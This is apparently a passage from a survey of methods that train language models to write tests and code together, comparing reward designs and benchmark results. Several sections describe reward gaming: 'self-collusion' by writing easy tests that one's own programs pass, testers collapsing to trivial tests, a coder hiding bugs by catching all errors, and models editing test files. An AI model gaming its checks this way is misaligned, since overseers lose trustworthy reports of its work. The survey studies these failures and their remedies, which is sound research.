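Li, Dai and colleagues also used their tester for best-of-N selection on APPS. Choosing the program that passed the most of ten generated tests gave a correct program 35.0% of the time with ATGen and 30.7% with UTGen. Human-written tests reached 38.3%. Generating more than ten tests didn't improve ATGen's results. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which trains the tester to find one decisive test and gives no credit for a varied set.

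In another experiment, a small coder, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved more problems from both APPS and Codeforces when its training reward came from ATGen's tests than when it came from tests by UTGen or the untrained 7B model. A better tester can therefore be useful for problems that have no trusted tests, although it first has to be trained on problems that have reference solutions.

### UTRL

ATGen does not train GPT-4o mini, which writes the programs, on the tests that break them. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) presents UTRL, a method that trains the coder as well as the tester. UTRL first appeared in August 2025. It starts with two copies of Qwen3-4B, one as tester and one as coder, and trains them in turn.

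The tester sees only the problem and writes a set of 12 tests. The coder writes eight programs for the same problem. The system runs every test on a reference solution, sets aside those that the reference fails, and runs the eight programs on the rest. The tester's reward is

0.85 × D + 0.15 × V

where D is the share of programs that fail at least one valid test, and V is the number of valid tests divided by 12 (or by the number of tests, if there are more than 12). "Valid" here means only that the reference passes.

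If 9 of the 12 tests are valid and together they catch 6 of the 8 programs, the reward is 0.85 × 6/8 + 0.15 × 9/12 = 0.75. Replacing a wrong test with a valid but easy one would add 0.0125, while catching one more program would add about 0.106, more than eight times as much. Nobody has to label the wrong programs in advance, because a correct program should pass every valid test and so can't count towards D.

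The fixed 12 in V stops a tester from getting full marks for a single trivial test, which it could do if V were the share of its tests that are valid. When Lee and colleagues defined V as that share, the tester ended up writing very few tests, all of them trivial.

They also varied the weight on D. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of problems solved when the tester's tests were used to choose among 32 programs from each of two coders.

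| Weight on D | Valid tests | Solved, Qwen3-4B coder | Solved, Qwen3-8B coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| 0.85 | 57.2% | 13.7% | 13.8% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 12.3% | 11.5% |

Rewarding validity alone produced the most correct tests but made worse choices than the mixture. Rewarding only the capture of programs did worst, because D ignores invalid tests and so doesn't penalize the tester for adding them. The gaps are small, about 6 to 22 problems out of 945, but the mixture did best with both coders. Over 40% of the mixture's tests were still wrong, but selection can tolerate that according to the condition in section 5.

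#### Taking turns

The tester's reward levelled off after about 50 training steps. Lee and colleagues then trained the coder for 330 steps, rewarding it for the share of valid tests that its programs passed, and then trained the tester for another 170 steps.

When the tester resumed training, its tests caught 37.5% of the coder's programs, down from 62.6%. The rate fell partly because more of the programs were correct. But the trained coder still solved only 15.3% of the evaluation problems, so most of the programs the tests didn't catch must have been wrong. The second round of training raised the tester's rate to 44.7%, and its tests also became more useful for choosing programs. A third round brought no notable improvement. Lee and colleagues expect that a larger tester could keep improving for longer.

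The table shows how well different tests chose among 32 programs on 945 contest problems, as the percentage of problems solved.

| Source of tests | Qwen3-8B coder | Qwen3-14B coder |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating official tests | 11.7 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-4B with UTRL | 14.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-14B with UTRL | 15.0 | 17.7 |
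| Official tests | 20.3 | 24.2 |

A 4-billion-parameter tester did better than GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, but much worse than the official tests. Lee and colleagues also scored 128 programs per problem with the generated tests and with the official ones, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The two models were about level on this measure, with a correlation of 0.79 for the 4B tester and 0.80 for GPT-4.1.

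They also compared UTRL with CURE, the system from section 5 that trains one model to write programs and tests, using the same starting model and the same 4,500 problems for both. The 8B coder solved 14.1% of problems with UTRL's tests and 9.7% with CURE's. The rankings from the two sets of tests agreed with the official ones about equally well (0.59 for UTRL and 0.58 for CURE).

The coder also improved, reaching 15.3%. The same model reached 15.9% when trained on official tests and less than 12% when trained on GPT-4o's tests. But UTRL uses the reference solution to remove every wrong test before it can affect the coder's reward, so the result doesn't show that a coder can safely train on unfiltered tests.

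### Correct tests first, then hard ones

UTRL and ATGen reward both correctness and difficulty from the start. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, separates them into two stages. Its method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), uses one model as both coder and tester.

In the first stage, the tester reads a problem and one of the coder's recent programs, which may be right or wrong. It earns a point if its test's expected result matches the reference solution's output and the test isn't a copy of an example in the problem statement. The second stage begins once about 75% of the tester's tests are correct. The tester then gets only programs that fail a trusted test, and it earns a point only if its own test is correct and breaks the program. The switch came after 200 training steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and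 after 40 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The coder's reward comes from trusted tests in both stages, so the tester's mistakes can't distort it.

The stages are in this order to avoid groups in which every attempt scores zero. When Xu and colleagues used the second-stage reward from the beginning, it stayed close to zero for many steps. The first stage gives the model a skill it can practise immediately. Once the tester usually states the right answer, it only needs to find a better input.

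The second stage also helps. Xu and colleagues gave a 7B model the same amount of training with and without it, then chose among 16 programs per problem on TACO. Adding the model's own tests to the public ones raised the share of problems solved from 35.8% to 36.7% with only the first stage, and from 36.3% to 39.4% with both. The tests from the first stage alone were correct but didn't distinguish well between the programs.

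These experiments don't show that the order beats a combined reward. Xu and colleagues compared their two stages with each stage's reward used alone. They didn't try a partial-credit reward like ATGen's, which also gives a weak tester something to learn from. ATGen's results suggest that the order matters less when the tester starts out stronger. Its untrained models already had attack rates of about 7% and 14%, and a tester rewarded from the start only for complete attacks eventually did as well as one that received partial credit. The first stage may therefore help most with models that almost never succeed at the full task.

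Another way to make success less rare is to give a valid test extra credit for breaking wrong programs besides the one it was aimed at, as *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) does. The extra credit encourages the tester to look for common mistakes. An invalid test still earns nothing.

The full TCS method did well compared with imitation, for which Xu and colleagues trained a second 7B model to copy correct programs and successful tests. Both models therefore learned from tests checked against a reference. The table shows the percentage of TACO problems solved by a single program and by the best of 16, chosen using one generated test per program.

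| 7B model | One program | Chosen with its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.4 | 18.7 |
| Trained by imitation | 18.9 | 27.3 |
| TCS | 24.1 | 35.4 |

Training the coder alone doesn't produce this effect. A 1.5B model trained only to write programs solved 11.2% of the problems, and using its own tests to choose among its programs raised that to just 11.9%. The same model trained only to write tests solved fewer, 7.9%, but choosing with its tests raised that to 15.4%.

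### What each method needs

All these testers can work without a reference solution once training is over. During training, they need somebody else's right answers.

| Method | What checks the tests | Where the faulty programs come from | Tester sees the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTGen | Reference solution | A model adds errors to correct programs | Yes |
| ATGen | Reference solution | Another model's natural mistakes, confirmed by trusted tests | Yes |
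| UTRL | Reference solution | The coder's attempts, with no need to confirm which are wrong | No |
| TCS | Reference solution | The model's own attempts, confirmed by trusted tests | Yes |
| CURE | Programs that pass trusted tests | The model's own attempts, labelled by trusted tests | No |

UTRL has the fewest data requirements, since it needs only problems with solutions. Lee and colleagues could use 15,249 problems from TACO. Xu and colleagues started with 25,433 TACO problems and kept only those with at least 50 trusted tests and a submitted solution that passed them all. That left 6,318 problems, about a quarter.

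The main version of CURE relies on trusted tests instead of a reference solution. Liang and colleagues point out that these tests serve the same purpose, because they determine which programs count as correct. Even *ACE* (2026), in which the tester writes inputs without stating any results, runs the candidate programs on trusted tests.

A mistake in the reference does more harm in training than in a single test run. Suppose the reference for the leap-year problem leaves out the rule about centuries. Every test that expects "yes" for 1900 will earn a reward, and every test that expects "no" will lose one, so the tester will learn the mistake. If a problem has several right answers and the system only compares outputs, the tester learns to predict whichever one the reference prints.

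The rewards in ATGen, UTRL and TCS also don't depend on whether the specification allows the input. If a program crashes on a forbidden input that the reference handles, the tester can earn the full reward for an invalid test. Running a validator first, as CodeHacker does (section 2), would prevent this. Without one, the attack rates in these papers may include attacks that use forbidden inputs.

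On real projects, tests are usually checked against the repair that the maintainers accepted, but a test that fits that repair may reject other correct ones (section 6). To discourage this, Tao and colleagues reward ExecCritic's tester in two steps. A test gets no reward unless it fails on the unrepaired code and passes on the accepted repair. If it does both, its reward depends on how well it separates correct from incorrect repairs in a collection of others. For example, a test that passes 9 of 10 correct repairs and fails 3 of 5 incorrect ones scores the average of 90% and 60%, or 75%. A test that requires a detail specific to the accepted repair will reject many correct alternatives and score badly.

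*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) also rewards tests for rejecting incorrect repairs, and adds mutants as targets. A repair counts as incorrect if it fails the project's official tests. A repair that passes may still have a bug, so the method leaves it out of the incorrect set without treating it as proven correct. Both methods need much more preparation than a contest problem does, because someone must collect many repairs and have a trusted way to label them.

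### Stronger coders and unfamiliar bugs

There is fairly encouraging evidence that a tester trained on one model's mistakes can also help choose among programs written by other models. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, choosing among them with tests from the 4B UTRL model solved 16.9% of problems, compared with 15.6% for GPT-4.1's tests. On LiveCodeBench, which wasn't part of its training, the same tester raised the share of problems solved by a Qwen3-4B coder to 59.9%, compared with 58.3% for GPT-4.1's tests. Xu and colleagues found that tests from their 7B model also helped choose among programs written by several strong commercial models, and helped more than those models' own tests.

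The commercial models in the UTRL comparison are much weaker than current ones, so a small trained tester may not beat the best tester now available. In the more recent ExecCritic results from section 6, the small Qwen tester still fell well short of GPT-5.6 Sol after training, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had no such training. A team that can use a model like GPT-5.6 Sol would choose the small tester mainly for its lower cost. None of the studies here trains a model that strong with these rewards.

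ATGen's lead over GPT-4-turbo nearly disappeared on the hardest bugs. Its attack rate was 51.2% against GPT-4-turbo's 26.7% on the easiest third of its evaluation, but 21.1% against 20.1% on the hardest third. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ATGen, because the hardest third consists of bugs that its own starting model tended to miss. Still, about four in five of its tests there failed to expose the bug or stated the wrong result.

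None of Gan and colleagues' testers had trained on TestCase-Eval, which was harder still. Even SCALF found a breaking input for only 24.5% of the programs, and it gave the right result for fewer than half of those inputs.

Gan and colleagues also tested the models on 30 real bugs from open-source Python projects, although the training had used only contest problems. The untrained model wrote a correct, bug-exposing test for two of them, the model trained with plain reinforcement learning for six, and SCALF for eight. Thirty bugs are too few to show that SCALF is better than plain reinforcement learning, and the researchers supplied the relevant code, so the testers didn't have to search a whole project for it. But some of what a tester learns from contest problems seems to help with ordinary software.

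## Training coder and tester together

UTRL trains its coder and tester in turns and uses a reference solution to keep wrong tests away from the coder. Other systems train both roles in every round, often with one model that writes both the programs and the tests. Each role then produces practice material for the other, which gets harder as the model improves. But a single model may also learn to raise its rewards without getting better at either job.

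### The incentive to write easy tests

Suppose the coder's reward is P, the share of tests that its program passes. The tester's reward is the average of V, the share of its tests that are valid, and 1 − P, the share that the program fails. If one model collects both rewards, its total is

P + ½V + ½(1 − P) = ½ + ½V + ½P

The total rises with P, so the model scores highest when its tests are valid and its programs pass them all. In the leap-year problem, a model whose program leaves out the rule about centuries would still earn the maximum of 1.5 if it tested just 2023 and 2024. It would earn only 1.0 for valid tests that the program always failed.

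Wang, Yan and colleagues, who built Code-A1, call this self-collusion and argue that it is a particular danger when the tester can read the program, because the tester can then choose tests that the program is sure to pass. They don't demonstrate this danger, since their only single-model system hides the programs from the tester. The danger also depends on how training assigns rewards. If each test is scored only by the tester's reward, an easy test still gets a lower reward than a hard one, even when the same model wrote the program.

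One remedy is to hide the program from the tester, which then can't tailor easy tests to it but also can't target a particular bug. Another is to base the coder's reward on trusted tests, so the model can't raise it by writing easy tests. A third is to train two separate models with opposed rewards, so the tester gains nothing when the coder succeeds.

The table shows how four systems handle the problem. The earliest is Sol-Ver, which Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning to Solve and Verify*.

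| System | Models | Tester sees the program | What decides which answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol-Ver | One | Not when it predicts results | Agreement between the model's own programs and tests |
| CURE | One | No | Trusted tests |
| Code-A1 | Two | Yes | Reference solution |
| ACE | One, with separate added weights for each role | No | Trusted tests |

### Sol-Ver and the trouble with agreement

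Sol-Ver starts with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and no trusted answers. The model first writes about 103,000 programming problems, using snippets of existing code for ideas. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. The model writes several programs for each problem.
2. It writes test inputs and works out the expected results by reasoning step by step and taking a majority vote.
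3. If at least one program passes all the tests for a problem, the system assumes that the program and the tests are correct. The model learns to imitate both.
4. The model learns to prefer the accepted program to programs that failed the tests, and the accepted result to other results it had proposed for the same input.

In the first round, only 45% of the problems produced a program and tests that agreed. Even then, both could be wrong. If the program and the test both leave out the rule about centuries, they both treat 1900 as a leap year, and the model learns to imitate them. The fourth step makes this worse because a correct program fails the test and becomes an example of what not to write, as does the correct expected result, "no".

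Sol-Ver has safeguards against trivial agreement between a program and its tests. For example, it picks tests with varied expected results, so a program that always returns "true" can't pass them all. That doesn't help when the program and the tests are based on the same misreading of the problem.

Sol-Ver's scores still rose over three rounds. The table gives percentages for two collections of problems.

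| Measure | MBPP, before | MBPP, after | LiveCodeBench, before | LiveCodeBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 38.6 | 41.0 | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Expected results that are correct | 42.7 | 51.8 | 20.1 | 41.5 |
| Wrong programs that pass the model's tests | 12.8 | 9.6 | 20.8 | 18.6 |

These scores are a better guide than the paper's headline percentages, some of which divide the gain by the final score instead of the starting score.

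Agreement was evidently correct often enough for the model to learn from it. In one problem, the task is to convert a number of seconds to whole minutes. For 3,781 seconds, the model gave the expected output as 3 after the first round, 61 after the second and 63, the correct answer, after the third. Some of the improvement may only reflect better formatting, since early tests were often formatted incorrectly.

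After all three rounds, nearly half of the expected results on MBPP were still wrong. Lin and colleagues tried to make the third round safer by requiring programs to pass tests from both earlier models. But those models agreed about three-quarters of the time, and combining them raised test accuracy on MBPP only from 51.0% to 51.1%.

Requiring a program to pass only some of the tests doubled the number of preference examples but made the trained model worse. After the first round, it solved 36.0% of MBPP problems, compared with 40.8% under the stricter requirement and 38.6% before training.

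A stricter check could prevent false agreement. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) replaces tests with formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A sound verifier never accepts a program that breaks its specification, so the model can safely learn from any program that passes. The method needs a formal specification and a programming language that supports such proofs, which rules out most ordinary code.

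### CURE's reward for tests

CURE, a system by Wang, Yang and colleagues, trains on problems that come with trusted tests but needs no reference programs. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and, without seeing them, 16 tests. The system runs every program on both the model's tests and the trusted ones. The coder's reward is the number of trusted tests its program passes, so the model can't raise it by writing easy tests.

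A program counts as correct if it passes every trusted test. The reward for one of the model's own tests then depends on what the correct programs do:

- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test scores 7 if all 6 correct programs pass it and 7 of the wrong ones fail it. A trivial test that every program passes scores 0, as does a nonsensical test that every program fails. A test that the correct programs fail and 4 wrong programs pass scores −4. The reward is lowest for tests that would mislead best-of-N selection because it is based on the condition in section 5.

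The labels can be wrong if the trusted tests miss a bug. In section 1, a faulty triple-sum program passed all eight tests supplied with the problem. CURE would count that program as correct, so a test that exposed its bug could not earn a positive reward. If none of the 16 programs is correct, CURE also can't distinguish a hard test from a wrong one.

The table shows averages over five collections of problems, in percent. Best-of-16 selection uses 16 of the model's own tests.

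| Model | Tests correct, before | Tests correct, after | One program, before | One program, after | Best-of-16, before | Best-of-16, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.3 | 60.0 | 30.2 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40.2 | 82.9 | 35.8 | 42.1 | 45.2 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.4 | 78.5 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 69.0 | 70.8 |

Averaged across the 7B and 14B models, training improved test accuracy by 37.8 points, coding by 5.3 and best-of-16 by 9.0. The models therefore improved much more at testing than at coding.

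Qwen3 4B, which reasons at length before answering, gained less than two points in coding and in best-of-16. It was trained for only 50 steps, compared with 350 for the others, so it might have gained more with longer training. But better tests also seem to help less when the coder is strong. When the trained 4B model wrote the tests for choosing among GPT-4o mini's programs, results were 5.5 points better on average than with GPT-4o mini's own tests. For the stronger GPT-4.1 mini, the difference was 1.8 points.

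A trained tester can also replace trusted tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained the 14B model for 150 steps with rewards from the 4B model's tests, and it improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. So a team might need trusted tests only once, to train the tester, if later problems are similar.

### Code-A1's opposed models

Code-A1, published in March 2026, uses separate models for the coder and the tester, so its tester can read the programs without a shared reward for easy tests. Both start as copies of the same Qwen2.5-Coder model, and they train on 9,688 difficult problems. Each problem goes through these steps:

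1. The coder writes eight programs.
2. For each program, the tester reads the problem and the code and writes eight sets of five tests.
3. The system runs a reference solution on every input. It discards repeated tests and inputs that cause errors. If the tester stated the wrong result, the system replaces it with the reference's output and keeps the test.
4. Each program runs on the new tests written for it and on tests from a store of past failures on the same problem.

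The store, which the paper calls the Mistake Book, keeps a count for each test. The count goes up by one when a program fails the test and down by one when a program passes it. When the count reaches zero, the test leaves the store.

Let H be the share of stored tests that a program passes and P the share of new tests. The rewards are

coder: (H + P) / 2

tester: ½V + ½ × (H − P + 1) / 2

where V is the share of the tester's tests that were valid as written. If a program passes 80% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones, the coder's reward is 0.6. If three of the tester's five tests were valid, its reward is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.65. When the store is empty, the coder's reward is simply P, and 1 − P replaces the last fraction in the tester's reward.

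The tester does best when its new tests are harder than the old ones. A wrong expected result lowers V, but the tester can still earn credit if the corrected test breaks the program. The tester's error never affects the coder's reward, so Code-A1, like UTRL, doesn't show that a coder can safely learn from uncorrected tests.

#### How much it helped the coder

The table shows each coder's average score, in percent, on three collections of Python problems. In the self-play version, one model plays both roles and writes its tests without seeing the programs.

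| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Tests supplied with the problems | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| Self-play | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 scored highest at every model size, and it raised the 1.5B and 3B models' scores by more than five points. But ordinary training with the supplied tests produced most of that gain. Code-A1 beat ordinary training by 0.7 points at 1.5B, 1.0 at 3B and 0.35 at 7B. The scores average 32 attempts per problem, which reduces the effect of luck in answering, but the 7B lead could easily disappear in a second training run. Code-A1 also requires training a second model of the same size.

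Wang, Yan and colleagues describe the supplied tests as human-annotated, but the problems come from KodCode, a dataset described as synthetic in its title. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how Code-A1 compares with human-written tests.

The paper also reports that Code-A1's 3B model scored 66.2%, compared with 64.3% for CURE's 7B model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because Code-A1 started with models specialised in code and CURE started with a general one.

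The testers improved too, but only slightly more than in self-play. A combined score multiplies the share of tests that are correct by the share of mutants that the tests kill. For the 7B model, this score was 14.7% before training, 19.5% after self-play and 19.7% after Code-A1. At all three model sizes, Code-A1's tests were correct more often than those from self-play, but sets of five tests killed fewer mutants. We would expect the opposite if reading the programs had taught the tester to write tests that catch more bugs.

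#### What happens when parts are removed

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, using only the 1.5B model. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Coder's average | Tests correct | Combined test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 56.95 | 27.05 | 7.14 |
| Tester can't see the program | 55.00 | 23.77 | 5.59 |
| Tester doesn't predict results | 56.59 | 11.18 | 2.43 |
| No store of past failures | 55.78 | 25.50 | 6.99 |

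Hiding the program from the tester lowered the coder's score by about two points. The two separate models then scored below the single self-play model, which reached 55.88%, also without access to the program when writing tests. Separate models therefore seem to help only because they make it safe to show the tester the program. Nobody has measured how much worse a single model would do with the same access.

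If the tester doesn't have to predict results, it only has to find inputs, and the reference supplies the answers. Training the tester this way hardly affected the coder. But the tester was then wrong almost nine times out of ten when it had to write a complete test, with both input and answer, so it would be of little use where no reference exists.

The store of past failures is meant to stop the coder from forgetting how to avoid old bugs. Removing it lowered the score on an extended version of HumanEval from 72.7% to 69.7%, a drop of about five of the 164 problems, but slightly raised the score on an extended version of MBPP. Forgetting may be a risk, but the evidence here comes from a few problems and the smallest model.

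The weight on validity in the reward also matters. With no weight on validity, the tester's combined score fell from 7.1% to 3.9% and training became unstable. The tester settled on trivial tests when the reward counted only validity.

A further experiment used a trained tester's output as a fixed set of tests for a new 1.5B coder. The new coder reached 56.75%, only 0.2 points below the coder trained against a changing tester. Most of Code-A1's small advantage over the supplied tests can therefore come from better tests, without the two models competing.

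### ACE and tests with no expected result

*ACE* avoids wrong expected results by not asking for any. One model writes 16 programs for a problem and, in a separate role, 16 inputs meant to make programs crash or run forever. The attacker sees only the problem. The system runs every program on every input and labels the inputs:

- An input is good if some programs fail and others finish normally.
- It is bad if every program finishes.
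- The system discards it if every program fails, because the input is probably invalid.

The attacker learns to produce more good inputs and fewer bad ones. The coder learns by imitating selected programs, at most two per problem. To be selected, a program must pass at least 80% of the trusted tests and finish normally on at least 30% of the attacker's inputs.

Suppose a program divides by n − 1 and crashes when n is 1. If other programs handle that case, ACE labels the input as good. This signal can reveal unhandled special cases, attempts to access positions beyond the end of a list, and loops that never stop, but not wrong answers from programs that finish. On the list [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], the faulty triple-sum program returns the same triple twice without crashing. If all the other programs also finish, ACE labels the list as bad, and the attacker learns to avoid one of the best tests for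 the problem.

ACE also misses any crash that every program shares, because it discards the input. A coder can pass the attacker's tests by catching every error and returning an arbitrary value, so that the program finishes normally but the bug stays hidden. The paper acknowledges this risk and leaves it to future work. The trusted tests will catch such a program only if they include an input that triggers the bug.

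The table shows the percentage of problems that ACE's models solved with one program, before training and after five rounds.

| Model | MBPP | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before | 25.6 | 41.7 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, after | 35.8 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 24.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 28.8 | 29.3 | 38.9 |

The models clearly improved, but it's hard to tell how much the attacker contributed. In one experiment, replacing the trained attacker with randomly varied prompts lowered the 4B model's score on CodeContests from 34.8% to 30.7%. But the main results list the full system at 46.7% on CodeContests, not 34.8%, apparently after the same training.

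ACE's claim to beat CURE is also doubtful. ACE reports that CURE's 4B model solved 33.3% of MBPP and 33.2% of LiveCodeBench, whereas Wang, Yang and colleagues reported 89.5% and 74.9%. Different prompts or answer-length limits might explain part of the gap, but ACE's set-up probably understates what CURE's model can do.

### Drift towards unrealistic bugs

Joint training can go wrong even when a trusted test suite checks every answer. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to insert bugs into correct programs and then repair them. The reward for inserting a bug was highest when the model could repair it on some attempts but not all. The bugs became harder, and the model got better at repairing them. But its success on realistic bugs, especially those written by people, rose at first and then fell. The tests could confirm that an edit broke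 the program, but not that a programmer might plausibly have made the same mistake.

Giving the coder and tester separate weights, as Code-A1 does to prevent collusion, didn't prevent drift. In a direct comparison, the average repair rate was 20.9% with shared weights and 19.6% with separate ones.

Supplying realistic examples worked better. Choi and colleagues mixed 900 reference bugs into the repair training and rewarded the bug writer for edits that resembled them. The average repair rate in their main experiment rose from 29.1% to 36.1%, and as few as 50 reference bugs helped. Most of the gain was on bugs written by language models. On human-written bugs, the rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, or fewer than two of the 127 tasks.

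The coders in CURE and Code-A1, like the one in ATGen, supply natural mistakes, since they are trying to solve the problem.

### Whole repositories

Sol-Ver, CURE, Code-A1 and ACE trained and evaluated models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on short Python functions and contest problems. Researchers have begun to extend joint training to whole software projects, but there the attacker usually plants a bug in working code instead of looking for one in a program that might be correct.

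Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, used one model, a version of Meta's Code World Model, in both roles. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model explores a project, works out how to run its tests and writes a change that breaks the code. It also removes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug.
2. The system checks that the tests pass on the original code and that some fail on the broken code. It also restores each changed file on its own, to confirm that every file contributes to the bug.
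3. In its other role, the model receives the broken project and the missing tests, which serve as the specification, and tries to repair the code.
4. Before scoring the repair, the system restores the original test files, so the model can't gain by editing them.

The original project serves as the reference solution. A bug that fails the checks earns −1. If all or none of the repair attempts succeed, the bug earns −0.8. Otherwise it earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. A bug that the model repairs in one of eight attempts earns 0.775, while one that it repairs in seven of eight earns −0.575. The reward therefore encourages the model to plant bugs that are hard but possible to fix.

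At first, the model mostly planted superficial one-line bugs. Wei and colleagues got more useful ones by asking it to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past changes. Training raised the model's scores by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. It also outperformed a version trained on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. This advantage is larger than any Code-A1 had over ordinary training, and the tasks were more realistic.

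Later work found much smaller gains from the same approach. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried it in *SWE-growth* with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and only 101 starting issues, and the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%. They had looked at 63 planted bugs, with four repair attempts on each. All four attempts failed on 47 of the bugs and all four succeeded on 3, so 79% of the bugs gave the model nothing to learn from. When every attempt fails, Group Relative Policy Optimization treats an impossible bug the same as one that is too hard for the current coder.

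Their remedy was to use a stronger model as a teacher. It repaired 17 of the 47 bugs at least once. The student first imitates the teacher's repairs on bugs that the student never fixes and the teacher fixes at least half the time. It then practises on bugs that it sometimes fixes but the teacher fixes more often. This raised the score on SWE-bench Pro to 31.7%.

A model trained without self-play, only by imitating the teacher on about 6,500 other tasks, scored 30.8%. Scores vary by about a point between evaluation runs, so the difference between this and the full method is too small to credit to self-play. The benefit of self-play was clearer on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks not used in training. Imitation alone lowered the score there from 11.0% to 9.8%, while the full method raised it to 17.2%.
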